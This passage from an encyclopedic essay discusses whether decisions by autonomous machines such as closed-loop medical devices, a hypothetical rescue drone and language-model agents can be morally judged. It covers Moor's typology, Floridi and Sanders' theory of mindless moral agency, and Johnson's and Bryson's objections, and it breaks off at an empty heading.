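# Moral evaluation of decisions made by autonomous machines

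## What it means for a machine to decide, and what can be judged

The moral evaluation of machine decisions is a topic in applied ethics. It concerns whether a device's actions can be right or wrong when no person chose each one and, if so, who or what should be judged for them. The question predates most of these devices. The philosopher James Moor published a paper called "Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?" in 1979. The question has become more practical since then because hospitals and public offices now run equipment that measures, calculates and acts with a person supervising from a distance or with no supervision.

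Some hospital bedside devices measure a patient's blood pressure and, when it drops, speed up the infusion of a drug that raises it, without a nurse approving each change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates these devices, calls them physiologic closed-loop controlled devices. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) also lists ventilators that adjust the oxygen supply to the oxygen level in a patient's blood, and machines that adjust an anaesthetic in response to brain activity. The agency expects such devices to make treatment steadier and reduce work for staff. It also warns that taking the clinician out of the process creates new hazards, such as flaws in the algorithm and automation bias, the habit of believing an automated system without checking it.

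The other case is invented. After a flood, a rescue drone has enough battery to reach only one of two sites, a block of flats to the north or a farmhouse to the south. Its radio link has failed, so nobody can tell it where to go. Its onboard software compares signs of life from each site, and the drone flies north.

### How a device decides

Engineers have a fairly settled way of dividing such a process into stages. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides what a system can automate into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. More simply, the device senses, estimates, selects and acts. The bedside device reads the pressure, estimates whether a drop is real or just the patient rolling over, selects a new infusion rate and turns the pump. The drone picks up signals, estimates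 how likely each site is to hold survivors, selects one and flies there.

In a minimal sense that everyone in the debate can accept, "deciding" is the selecting step, in which the device uses its estimate to choose one of several available actions. This does not imply that the device has a mind. Parasuraman and colleagues add that a designer can automate each step to a different degree, which matters for any later judgement. If the bedside device stops after estimating and shows a nurse its estimate, it has given advice and the nurse decides. A choice that looks callous may also turn out to be a sound choice based on a bad estimate.

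How the device selects an action depends on how it was built. With fixed rules, an engineer specifies, for example, that the pump speeds up by one step when the pressure is below a certain level. Anyone who reads the rule can predict what the pump will do. In a sense, the engineer made the decision months earlier, for every patient at once, and the device only detects which case applies.

A learned classifier is different because nobody wrote its rule. Training adjusts a large set of numbers until the system's outputs match the examples it is given. Müller (2020) writes in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that the programmer of a neural network does not really know which patterns in the data the system has used, and that those patterns can shift as new data or feedback comes in. His examples of outputs range from a restaurant recommendation to "donor organ will be given to another patient".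 People still choose the training data, and usually the cut-off above which an estimated risk sets off an alarm, but they do not choose the individual verdicts, even in advance. The FDA guidance makes no specific recommendations on machine learning and asks manufacturers to discuss such designs with the agency directly.

Agents built on language models are less constrained still, because nobody has to list their possible actions beforehand. A language model is a system trained to continue text. Developers turn it into an agent by putting it in a loop: the model receives a goal and a description of the situation and writes out a next step, other software carries out that step (by looking up a record, say, or placing an order), and the result goes back to the model as more text. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) discusses such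 systems in medicine and describes the difference as the ability to execute adaptive actions in real time alongside predefined ones. It also notes that the systems envisaged for healthcare vary a lot in how far they would run without supervision, and that some would amount to ordinary decision support. A language-model agent also produces text that reads like a person's reasons. Whether that text gives the actual reason for the action is a hard question, and one that doesn't arise when a machine follows a fixed rule.

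### Autonomy, agents and patients

Engineers would call all of these devices autonomous, meaning that they can select and carry out actions without a person directing each one. This machine autonomy comes in degrees. For Immanuel Kant, by contrast, a will is autonomous when it gives itself the moral law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* similarly distinguishes a technical notion of autonomy, which is relative and gradual, from a stronger one on which philosophers base responsibility and personhood. Having one kind does not imply having the other. A drone with a dead radio link has plenty of machine autonomy, but that does not show that it could bind itself to a principle, and a paralysed patient may have Kant's autonomy in full while being able to do almost nothing unaided. It is therefore a mistake to argue that the drone answers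 for flying north because it is autonomous and autonomous beings answer for what they do, since the argument switches from the machine sense of "autonomous" to the stronger one.

"Agent" also has more than one meaning. In computer science, an agent is roughly anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal, which the drone clearly does. The standard definition in philosophy requires the capacity to act intentionally, and whether the drone has that capacity is disputed. A moral agent is something that can do moral good or wrong. Brey (2014) describes the traditional notion as covering beings that are capable of acting morally and that others expect to do so. The rival views disagree mainly about what else moral agency requires, such as a mind.

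Moral responsibility is a narrower idea. To be morally responsible for an action is to be a fitting target of praise or blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts share. The person must have a causal connection to the outcome and some control over it, she must know and be able to consider the possible consequences of her action, and she must be free to choose that action. The drone meets the causal condition well enough, but it meets the knowledge condition only if a calculated estimate counts as knowledge, and few people would say it chooses freely. Its programmers were free to choose, but they could not foresee this flood and had no control over the drone on the day. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm and no person seems to meet the conditions for blame.

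Accountability, as the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders use the word, asks for less. Something is accountable if it is the source of a morally good or bad action, whether or not praise or blame makes sense. Their comparison, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing reports, is with search-and-rescue dogs. A dog that finds someone under the rubble is the source of a good deed, and handlers can correct a dog that behaves badly, but hardly anyone holds dogs morally responsible. (Lawyers and managers tend to use "accountable" for a duty to explain oneself, which is a different idea.)

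A moral patient is something one can wrong, something whose interests count for their own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on AI ethics gives the example of simple animals, which are patients but not agents because they can feel pain but cannot make justified choices. Philosophers have usually assumed that every moral agent is also a patient, but machines give reason to doubt this.

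"The moral status of machines" therefore covers two questions, and it helps to say which one is meant. One is about agency, such as whether the drone did wrong by leaving the farmhouse. The other is about patienthood, such as whether the rescue team wrongs the drone by flying it into a burning building, knowing that it will not come back. Evidence on one question does little to answer the other. For example, a flawless record of choosing rescue sites doesn't show whether anything can go well or badly for the drone itself. Gunkel, in *The Rights of Machines*, complains that work on healthcare robots concentrates on controlling their decisions for the sake of human rights, and largely leaves out how people ought to treat the robots.

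### Four things a moral judgement can be about

The question of whether the drone's flight was right is still too vague, because it could be about the outcome, the single decision, the procedure that produced that decision, or the agent.

More detail shows how these can differ. Before the drone set off, its receiver had picked up several mobile phones at the flats and none at the farmhouse, and its heat camera had recorded far more warmth at the flats. The drone flew north to the flats and found nobody, and an old man drowned at the farmhouse. The residents of the flats had left in a hurry without their phones, and the warmth came from a generator.

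The outcome was bad, since a man died whom the drone could have reached. The decision still looks defensible, because the phone signals and the heat camera both pointed north, and a careful rescue coordinator with the same readings would have gone there too. Now suppose an investigator finds that the software counts phones and ignores the heat camera. This made no difference that day because the two agreed. But the procedure is a bad one, because on other days it will make the drone pass over people without phones, such as small children.

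The last thing to judge is the agent, and the other three verdicts don't determine this one. If the drone is a moral agent, we can say that it was the source of a bad result, and perhaps take it out of service. If it isn't, only people can be judged as agents. The programmer who took the shortcut with the phones may deserve criticism even though the shortcut killed nobody this time.

Each verdict can also change without the others. If a family had been in the flats, the outcome would have been good, but the decision and the procedure would have been the same. If the software had also used the heat camera, the procedure would have been better, but the old man would still have drowned. Anyone who believes that a good decision has to rest on good reasons will reject this separation, and will say that the drone went north for a poor reason and matched the careful coordinator only by luck. On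 that view, a fault in the procedure is also a fault in the decision, and much of the later disagreement about machines is about whether this is true.

A further judgement, easily confused with these, is whether it is appropriate to use a particular decision-maker. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), separates this from the decision-maker's competence. A robot might be perfectly competent to choose a person's next meal, but she could still justifiably prefer to choose for herself. Even if the drone did well on all four counts, we would still have to judge whether the rescue service should have given it the choice, and that judgement is about the rescue service.

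### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

The same article describes Moor's 2006 classification, the most common starting point for writers on machine ethics. It sorts machines by the role ethics plays in what they do.

An ethical-impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time, and a pillbox that beeps when a dose is due would be a medical example. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety, such as a cash machine that limits daily withdrawals. The bedside device is an implicit ethical agent if its makers set a maximum dose that it cannot exceed.

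Moor is mainly interested in explicit ethical agents, which can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. He thinks of them as acting *from* ethics, whereas the cash machine only acts according to it. For example, he considers the relief effort after Hurricane Katrina dangerously incompetent, and thinks a robot that distributed aid and made the triage decisions about whom to help first might do it more competently and more fairly. A full ethical agent has the features people usually attribute to one another, such as consciousness, free will and intentionality (having mental states that are about something). Any normal adult is a full ethical agent, including the triage nurse in an emergency department.

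The drone is harder to classify. It compares two sites on a single score and has no conflicting principles to weigh, so "implicit" seems the safer label. That label would be less secure if its makers had it simulate the consequences of each flight and rank them by the harm to people. Roboticists have tried something close to this. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* describes a robot with a "consequence engine", an internal simulation that estimates the results of its actions, and then uses Moor's scale to consider how close such a robot comes to moral agency. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, concedes that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree, and that one machine can be of several kinds at once. In 2009 he still called even a sophisticated explicit ethical robot futuristic. Language models now write moral justifications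 on request, so they at least look like explicit agents, although the text alone does not show what drives their actions.

One weakness of the classification is that its levels depend on different objects of judgement. Whether a machine is an ethical-impact agent depends on outcomes. Moor gives the example of a program that stores years as two digits. It compares dates correctly until the end of 1999 and wrongly afterwards, so he counts it as an ethical-impact agent before 2000 and an unethical one thereafter, even though its code has not changed. Whether a machine is an implicit or explicit agent depends on design and procedure, and whether it is a full agent depends on what sort of thing it is. Getting better at its job does not by itself move a machine up a level. Wandmacher (2016) goes further in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, arguing that Moor's weaker "ethical agents" are not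 agents at all. It seems safest to treat the scheme as a vocabulary for describing machines and to leave open which of them, if any, are moral agents.

### Where the views part

Recent surveys tend to find two camps. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) contrasts accommodating views, on which AI systems could in principle meet the requirements for moral agency, with sceptical ones, on which present systems do not. It is useful to distinguish four views. Floridi and Sanders hold that a machine can be a moral agent without a mind if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptive at a suitable level of abstraction, meaning the set of observable features one chooses to describe it by. Deborah Johnson and Joanna Bryson hold, on different grounds, that only people are or should be moral agents, and that calling machines agents draws attention away from those who build and use them. Bernd Carsten Stahl,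 who asked whether computers can use information to act morally in a way similar to humans (Stahl 2004), represents the view that a moral decision requires an understanding of what is at stake and the ability to act for reasons. Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel hold that a machine's moral status depends on how people relate to it and treat it.

Cases cannot settle many of the disagreements between these views, but they can help with three questions. The first, which the drone case addresses, is whether a good outcome is enough to make a decision good. The second is whether a device's overall performance figures would reveal its moral faults, or whether a bedside device could score well and still wrong some of its patients. The third is whether tests of behaviour can show moral competence or only moral performance. Moral performance is producing acceptable outputs, and moral competence is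 producing them because of the morally relevant considerations.

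## The view that machines can be moral agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004) make probably the best-known case for counting machines as moral agents. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, they argue that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility, which they call "mindless morality". They don't predict that machines will become conscious, and their argument would be the same if machines did.

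Floridi and Sanders were reacting to an imbalance in ethics. Environmental philosophers had greatly expanded the range of things that people can wrong to include animals and much of the natural world, but hardly anyone had expanded the range of things that can do wrong. Ethicists and lawyers did treat companies and governments as agents, but understood them to consist ultimately of people. A machine that causes harm its makers neither chose nor foresaw is hard to account for in this way, and Floridi and Sanders wanted a definition of "moral agent" that could include it.

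### Levels of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders take their method from computer science. They think disagreements about whether something is an agent arise largely because people have not said which of its features they are considering. What they call an observable is a variable with a fixed range of possible values, together with a statement of which feature of the system it represents. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. The observer's choice of set determines what her description can include.

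Their illustration is an overheard conversation. Anne, a collector, says that "it" has an anti-theft device and has had only one owner. Ben, who tinkers in his spare time, notices that the engine is not the original and that the body has fresh paint. Carole, an economist, talks about the stable market value and the price of spare parts. They are probably discussing a car, although it could be a motorcycle or an aeroplane. None of them contradicts the others, because each uses a different set of observables. If Delia joins in and uses both Anne's and Ben's observables, her level is lower than either of theirs, meaning it contains more detail.

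Floridi and Sanders want to treat agency as Alan Turing treated intelligence. Turing fixed a level of abstraction, a typed conversation, and asked what a machine would have to do to count as intelligent at that level, without defining intelligence itself. Floridi and Sanders deny that any level is as good as another, because some explain more or fit the data better. This matters to their argument because many critics complain that the choice of level is arbitrary.

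### Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability

To find the right level for agency, Floridi and Sanders start from a human being called Jan and describe Jan as thinly as possible, as something that brings about changes in its surroundings. At this level Jan is no different from an earthquake. Earthquakes hardly count as agents, so the description must have left out too much. They then add observables until the earthquake drops out, and arrive at three conditions:

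- Interactivity: the agent and its environment can act on each other.
- Autonomy: the agent can change its state without this being a direct response to something done to it.
- Adaptability: the agent's interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, so that it appears to learn from experience.

"Autonomy" here is a technical condition that differs greatly from Kant's idea and slightly from machine autonomy in general. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026), in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, explain it with a pendulum, which is autonomous in this sense but neither interactive nor adaptive. A rock meets none of these three conditions, and a program that screens job applications seems to meet all of them. Whether the rock counts as interactive, however, depends on the level of abstraction. Someone who watches it for thirty seconds sees no interaction,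 but a record covering thousands of years would show the weather wearing it away.

Adaptability is the hardest condition for existing devices to meet, so the theory counts fewer of them as agents than it first appears to. The bedside blood-pressure device may change its infusion rate all day, but if it follows fixed rules, it never changes the rules themselves. The rescue drone also compares sites in a fixed way. Neither would be an agent on this theory, at least to someone who only watches it work. A learned classifier that its makers freeze before selling would also fail the condition when observed on the ward, although someone who had watched its training might say that it adapts.

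It can also be hard to tell whether a device meets a condition. In Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri's summary of the theory, an ordinary thermostat is interactive and adaptive but not autonomous. Floridi and Sanders say that a hospital thermostat that also monitors patients is, in its basic form, neither autonomous nor adaptive. Perhaps the two descriptions use different levels of abstraction. But if a thermostat can gain or lose adaptability so easily, the criteria need to be stated more carefully. Lucas (2012), in *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, calls the examples particularly problematic and systematically tabulates how the three conditions relate, to suggest where the account needs strengthening.

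### The matchbox machine

The most useful example is Menace, a machine made of matchboxes and beads that plays noughts and crosses. The computer scientist Donald Michie described it in 1961. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position in which it might have to move, counting symmetrical positions as one. Each box contains coloured beads, and each colour stands for a legal move. To make a move, the operator finds the box for the current position and takes out a bead at random.

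Menace learns because the operator changes the beads after each game. If Menace lost, the operator removes one bead for each move it made, so those moves become less likely next time. After a draw the operator duplicates those beads, and after a win the operator quadruples them. After enough games, the losing moves disappear from the boxes and Menace never loses again.

Floridi and Sanders describe Menace at three levels. Someone who watches a single game sees Menace respond to its opponent and choose moves that the board does not fully determine, so it is interactive and autonomous. But one game is not enough to show whether its way of playing changes. Someone who watches a whole tournament can see from the results that it does, so at this level Menace is also adaptive, and is therefore an agent. A third observer, who can see the boxes, the beads and the operator's instructions, sees fixed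 procedures for drawing the beads and updating them. The apparent change in the rules is only a change in the contents of some matchboxes, so at this level Menace is not adaptive and is not an agent.

They take Menace to be representative of machine learning in general, and the point also applies to newer systems. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, adopt the same three criteria as a basis for agency but deny that current AI meets them. Their model of a basic agent is a bacterium, which keeps adjusting to its surroundings to survive. They argue that AI systems pursue objectives set by someone else, and that language models cannot learn from experience as it happens.

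The second of these claims looks weak if one takes levels of abstraction seriously. A language-model agent may keep written notes from one task and read them before the next. An observer who sees only its behaviour will see it improve, whereas an engineer who can see both the notes and the unchanged model will see a fixed system receiving different input. The same is true of Menace, which has beads instead of notes. The claim about objectives is a better objection, but it adds a requirement that Floridi and Sanders do not make, which is that an agent's goals be its own. Formosa and colleagues arrive at a stricter standard because they include this requirement.

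### The hospital case

Floridi and Sanders then add a criterion to distinguish *moral* agents from other agents. An action is morally qualifiable if and only if it can cause moral good or evil, and an agent is a moral agent if and only if it is capable of such an action. They intend this criterion to be neutral between ethical theories. It leaves open whether an action should ultimately be judged by its results or by the intentions behind it.

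They then imagine watching hospital security footage of two entities, H and W, looking after a patient. Both respond to her presence, record facts about her health, make flexible decisions of their own (about the room's temperature, for instance), and revise their procedures based on which treatments have worked. Then, in what are presumably alternative endings, H kills the patient and W cures her. One of the two is human and the other is artificial.

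Floridi and Sanders challenge the reader to say which agent is artificial. They argue that both are moral agents, because both acts were morally qualifiable and both agents met the three conditions. They say that a reader who cannot tell the two apart at this level of abstraction has to agree that the class of moral agents includes artificial ones.

This argument is incomplete as it stands, because H and W might differ in a feature that an observer cannot see, just as a drug and a placebo can look identical to a patient. But the case does shift the burden of proof to anyone who thinks that only one of H and W is a moral agent. They now have to name the missing feature and explain why it matters. Floridi and Sanders consider four candidates: goals, intentions, freedom and responsibility.

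### Goals, intentions and freedom

They leave goal-directed behaviour off the list of observables. Software can pursue goals and revise how it pursues them, so including such behaviour would not distinguish H from W. They also want the theory to cover groups and organisations, where talk of goals can get in the way.

A more serious objection is that a moral agent must intend its actions and be aware of performing them. Floridi and Sanders reply that nobody can observe such states from outside. Requiring them assumes a God's-eye view of the agent or private access to its mind, and we have neither when we judge other people in practice. They think intentions matter later, when we ask whether an agent deserves praise or blame. They also point out that a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, could regard people as sources of more or less welfare even if people were mindless zombies.

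Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri have a good answer to the first part of this reply. Nobody directly feels another person's pain either, yet other people's pain is central to morality. They seem right that a feature can be relevant even if it is hard to verify. Floridi and Sanders have shown that a test for moral agency cannot look for intentions directly, but a good test might still have to look for evidence of them. This answer does not refute the part of the reply about stages, which depends on whether being a moral agent can be separated from being responsible.

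Floridi and Sanders claim that artificial agents are already free in the sense of being non-deterministic. They argue that the agents in their example, H and W, could each have acted differently if they had chosen differently, and could have chosen differently because they are informed, interactive, autonomous and adaptive. Floridi and Sanders are glad to avoid the old debate about determinism because, they complain, nobody in it specifies a level of abstraction.

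This is the least convincing of their replies. They explain that a system typically looks non-deterministic because the chosen level leaves out whatever would determine its next state. Freedom of that kind can disappear when someone inspects the system's inner workings. Some randomness would remain in Menace, since the operator draws a bead at random, but "Menace would have played in the corner if a red bead had come out" is not much like saying that a nurse could have chosen otherwise. Their best option is to say that an agent needs more freedom than this only when the question is one of blame. Their case would then depend, again, on separating moral agency from responsibility.

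### Agents without responsibility

Floridi and Sanders say that only the objection from responsibility has real strength, since it would be ridiculous to scold a machine or put it on trial. If a moral agent is by definition something one could in principle put on trial, machines are not moral agents.

Floridi and Sanders answer that this definition treats all moral evaluation as if it were about responsibility. They offer several cases of moral evaluation without responsibility. Parents tell small children that they have done something good or bad long before the children are responsible for what they do. Floridi and Sanders add the search-and-rescue dog, which will never be responsible, to answer the objection that evaluating children this way only makes sense because they will become responsible later. The search is only a game to the dog, but they still count it as a moral agent because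 it is a source of good. Their last case is Oedipus, who did everything he could to avoid killing his father and marrying his mother and then did both. They regard him as the source of those evils but not as responsible for them, and think this is what makes the story tragic.

These cases support their distinction between accountability and responsibility. To be responsible for an action, and not just accountable for it, an agent must have had the right intentional states. So if W is the machine, it is accountable for curing the patient but not responsible for it.

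The dog example shows that we can identify the source of a good result without praising anyone in the full moral sense, but it is less clear that the dog is a *moral* agent rather than just a very useful animal. A critic can describe a rescue completely by saying that the dog found a missing man, that this was good for him, and that the handler deserves the credit. Floridi and Sanders would say that the first two claims are all they mean by moral agency, so much of the disagreement is about what to call it.

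If bacteria meet the three conditions, as Formosa and colleagues' account suggests, the theory also seems to have the odd implication that bacteria which kill a patient are morally accountable for her death. Floridi and Sanders may be willing to accept this, since they already say that animals can be moral agents and describe a larger class of moral agents as the theory's main drawback.

Floridi and Sanders consider a fifth objection, which is that it is unclear what anyone would gain by counting machines as moral agents despite the drawbacks. They answer that it would end the insistence on always finding somebody to blame. Large teams write software, using components of uncertain origin, and managers' decisions can matter as much as programmers'. If the programs also learn, there may be no individual who was the source of a particular harm. Identifying the machine as the source directs attention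 to what needs changing. They suggest a scale of responses modelled on how societies censure people: monitor and modify the machine, disconnect it, or delete it without a backup. They note that antivirus programs already treat infected files in much this way. Floridi (2013) returned to the argument in a paper on distributed morality, where he connects the growing interest in non-human agents with the spread of systems that combine several agents of different kinds.

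Floridi and Sanders say that engineers who correct a harmful machine are not punishing it, any more than people punish a river by building higher banks. This comparison causes trouble for their theory, which does not count a river as an agent. If the proper response to an accountable machine is the same as the proper response to a flood, it is hard to see what the word "moral" adds. The best answer is probably that people can hold the machine to a standard. A hospital can sensibly ask whether a machine that treats patients is performing acceptably, but nobody asks this about a river. The theory therefore needs an account of the standard.

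### The threshold function

Floridi and Sanders define moral good and evil mathematically. A threshold function takes the values of all the observables at a given level of abstraction and returns a single value. People agree beforehand on a maximum for that value, called the tolerance. An agent is morally good if its actions always keep the value within the tolerance, and morally evil if any action pushes the value above it.

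Their example is a futuristic version of the hospital thermostat. It counts as an agent because it can regulate its own criteria for operating. It observes the patients' well-being as well as the temperature, and it controls the heating. The threshold function is the distance between the patients' actual and desired well-being. The thermostat is good if and only if it keeps that distance within the tolerance.

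They don't work through any numbers, but it is easy to do so. Suppose the hospital measures a patient's well-being on two scales from 0 to 1, one for warmth and one for sleep. The desired state is (1, 1). On a cold night the patient's actual state is (0.8, 0.7), so she is 0.2 short on warmth and 0.3 short on sleep. The ordinary straight-line distance between the two points is

√(0.2² + 0.3²) = √0.13 ≈ 0.36.

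The thermostat passes if the hospital has set the tolerance at 0.4. At 0.3 it fails and is morally evil by the definition, even though the thermostat, the room and the patient are the same in both cases.

Suppose the ward has two patients, one at a distance of 0.1 from her desired state and the other at 0.6. If the hospital averages these distances, the result is 0.35, which is within the tolerance of 0.4, so the thermostat is good. If the hospital uses the distance of whoever is worst off, the result is 0.6 and the thermostat is evil. A more literal reading of the definition would put all the patients' scores into one list and measure a single distance, √(0.1² + 0.6²), or about 0.61, which also fails. The flaw in this method is that the total grows with the number of patients. Ten patients who are each only 0.15 from their desired state produce a total of about 0.47, so the thermostat fails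 even though every patient is doing fairly well.

The definition also requires a good agent to stay within the tolerance at all times. A thermostat that keeps its patients comfortable for ten years and then exceeds the tolerance for one minute is not a good agent. This is awkward for machines that learn, since they usually make mistakes at first. In *Artificial Evil*, the source of the threshold function, Floridi and Sanders (2001) counted an email filter as bad if it misplaced any message. In 2004 they preferred to allow a fixed percentage of errors, because the filter keeps adapting. That is sensible, but it shows how much the moral evaluation depends on the choice of function.

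The mathematics also makes the theory less neutral. The criterion for a moral agent left open whether intentions matter when judging an action, but a threshold function can only use observables at the chosen level, and the level at which H and W are indistinguishable contains no intentions. Two thermostats that produce the same readings must get the same verdict, even if they arrived at them differently. Someone who believes that good decisions require good reasons will therefore reject the theory.

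### Does the agent disappear at the designer's level?

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, accept the method of abstraction but use it to argue against Floridi and Sanders's conclusion. They distinguish the user's view of a machine from the designer's, and they treat the machine as running on a table, roughly a list of what to do in each situation. If the machine cannot modify its table, a designer who looks at the table can tell the machine apart from a human being. They conclude that such a machine is not a moral agent and that its designer bears full responsibility for what it does. They argue that the designer retains strong moral responsibility even if the machine can modify its table completely, learns, has a kind of intentionality, and meets all of Floridi and Sanders's conditions.

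The second argument is compatible with the theory. Floridi and Sanders call machines accountable but never responsible, so the designer can keep as much responsibility as Grodzinsky and colleagues want. A hospital that buys a badly designed thermostat can blame the manufacturer and also identify the thermostat as the source of the harm. The critique does rule out misusing the theory to excuse a manufacturer on the grounds that its machine was a moral agent.

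The first argument is a more direct challenge, but Floridi and Sanders had already said that Menace stops being an agent when one can see the boxes, so they can accept that agents disappear at the designer's level. Their best reply is that the same might happen to people. A neuroscientist with a complete record of Jan's brain might see Jan's learning as one more change of state under fixed laws, in which case Jan would not be adaptive at the neuroscientist's level. Floridi and Sanders leave open whether such a model of a human being is possible. If it is, a test that disqualifies machines because their adaptability vanishes at some level would disqualify Jan too. Grodzinsky and colleagues could answer that Jan, unlike the machine, has no designer to take the responsibility. That is true, but it concerns who is responsible and doesn't show that the machine was not the source.

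Choosing which level to use remains difficult. Floridi and Sanders say that a level that hides the code suits modern software, because users normally cannot read the code. By this reasoning, the hospital thermostat may stop being a moral agent if its maker publishes its code, even though it heats the ward exactly as before. They could reply that publication would change very little with a large learned system, because even its programmers cannot tell from its numbers what it has learned. The level at which the system no longer counts as an agent would then exist in principle, but nobody could use it to understand or correct the machine.

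That is a fair practical reply, but it changes what the theory is about. "The thermostat is a moral agent" now means something like "people who deal with the thermostat do best to treat it as the source of what it does". Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri press this point, arguing that the theory slides from the claim that something counts as a moral agent at some level of abstraction to the claim that it really is one. In their view, levels of abstraction help us organise what we know but cannot settle what a thing is. They also report Deborah Johnson and K. W. Miller's objection that morality already has its own level and concepts, so choosing a different level requires an independent reason. Lucas goes further and argues that no level of abstraction is natural, and that the one chosen for moral agents is too artificial and simple to characterise morality.

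Floridi and Sanders can accept part of this. They say that an agent can't be identified apart from a level of abstraction, and they offer criteria for choosing a level well, such as explanatory power. But they give no argument that the level that best explains a machine's behaviour is also the right one for judging it morally. The two could easily differ, since the level that best predicts what a thermostat in a hospital ward will do might leave out whether the patients agreed to have it there.

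### Who makes the moral choice?

The worked example raises another objection: the moral choices seem to belong to the hospital, since the thermostat only keeps one number below another. People decided to measure warmth and sleep and to count them equally. They also chose between the average patient and the worst-off patient, and set the tolerance at 0.4.

Floridi and Sanders themselves state that human beings identify the tolerance by exercising ethical judgement, and *Artificial Evil* describes the mathematical structure behind the threshold function as encapsulating human value judgement. In one example, they call a version of Menace inside a commercial computer game unethical if it still loses after a reasonable learning period, because players would find it too easy and the game might fail in the market. It is hard to believe that a box of beads has done wrong by losing at noughts and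 crosses. Any moral significance the standard has comes entirely from the people who wanted the game to sell.

The best reply is that choosing a standard is different from meeting it. Hospitals limit how long nurses may leave a patient waiting, but the nurses still make their own decisions. Floridi and Sanders add that the thresholds we apply to human beings also come from various forms of consensus, although people can seldom put them into numbers. If an agent could not be the source of its actions because others set its standard, hardly any human being would be the source of their own actions.

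Treating a machine as a moral agent works well if the machine adapts. A hospital may choose the tolerance of an adaptive thermostat without choosing to let a particular room go cold at night, and perhaps nobody could have predicted that the thermostat would come to do so. The approach works much less well for a device with fixed rules, because the engineer who wrote them settled in advance what would happen in each case. This fits the theory, which denies that such a device is an agent when the observer can see its fixed rules.

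The comparison with the nurse fails in one respect, because she can say that the limit is too loose, or that it makes no sense for a frightened patient, and can break it for that reason. The futuristic thermostat can change its own criteria for operating, but none of the three conditions requires it to be able to question the standard by which others judge it. Floridi and Sanders don't need it to, because being accountable only means being the source. If a moral agent must be able to object to a bad standard, it has to understand what the standard is for, and no tolerance setting can give it that understanding.

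## The view that only people are moral agents

Deborah Johnson thinks Floridi and Sanders choose the wrong way to describe a machine before they ask whether it is an agent. In *Computer systems*, Johnson (2006) argues that a level of abstraction is irrelevant to moral agency if it separates the machine's behaviour from the people who design and use it. A thermostat heats a hospital ward because an engineer designed it to, a hospital bought it and somebody set it. A description that covers only the thermostat and the temperature leaves out the people Johnson thinks we should judge.

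She concludes that computer systems are moral entities but not moral agents, and she gives both claims equal weight. She criticises writers who treat computers as independent agents, and also those who infer that morality applies only to the people who use computers.

### The condition machines fail

Johnson adopts a standard theory of action, on which a piece of behaviour is an action, and so open to moral evaluation, only if it meets five conditions:

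1. The agent has an internal state made up of mental states such as beliefs and desires, and one of these is an intending to act.
2. There is an outward event, such as a movement of the agent's body.
3. The internal state causes the outward event.
4. The outward event has an effect.
5. The effect is on a patient, someone it can help or harm.

The bedside blood-pressure device meets the last four conditions. Its motor turns, its software's state causes the turning, the drug flows faster, and someone gets better or worse. But Johnson denies that computers have mental states. She adds that even if we stretched the term to cover a computer's internal states, none of them would be an intention to act, because such an intention arises from an agent's freedom.

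Johnson gives the example of two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary. Each has a gun within reach. John picks his up and shoots Mary, and Jack does nothing. Johnson says that John formed an intending to act and Jack didn't, and that this difference comes from their freedom.

A defender of machine agency could reply, as Floridi and Sanders do, that some machines are non-deterministic too. Johnson answers that we have no way of knowing whether a computer's non-determinism is like ours in the way that matters morally. She admits that human non-determinism is somewhat mysterious.

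This is a weak basis for her claim that computers can *never* be moral agents. If we can't know whether the two kinds of non-determinism are alike, we should suspend judgement. In the example of John and Jack, if nothing about John explains why he fired and Jack didn't, the shot looks more like bad luck than a free choice. If something does explain it, such as a worse temper, she would need to show that a machine could not have an equivalent.

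### Landmines and programs that learn

The more persuasive part of Johnson's argument does not depend on free will. Designers make a computer system to respond to certain inputs with certain outputs, whereas nobody designed the fallen branch that a person throws as a spear. Johnson says that this design gives the system a kind of intentionality, meaning that it is directed at something. A user with her own intentions then activates the system. Johnson wants moral evaluation to cover the designer, the system and the user together.

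Johnson's simplest example is a landmine that explodes under a child many years after a battle. Neither the designers nor the soldiers who laid the mine intended to kill that child, and none of them was nearby. But people's intentions explain why the mine was in that field and why it exploded when someone stepped on it. She therefore treats the mine neither as a natural hazard, like a falling rock, nor as an agent.

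Johnson then considers a program that spreads a worm to vulnerable computers and learns from each attempt, until neither its designer nor its user knows precisely how it works. She says this makes no difference. The program learns in the way its designer programmed it to learn, and people who release a program they don't fully understand are taking a risk. She thinks it is dangerous to call such a program an independent agent, because this encourages people to believe that technology develops by its own logic and discourages them from scrutinising its design.

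Joanna Bryson reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (2018), she treats the moral status of machines, both as agents and as patients, as something people decide when they build machines and make rules about them. She argues that people should give machines neither status. Johnson's argument would fail if someone built a computer that freely formed intentions, but Bryson could still say that nobody should have built it.

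### Moral factors

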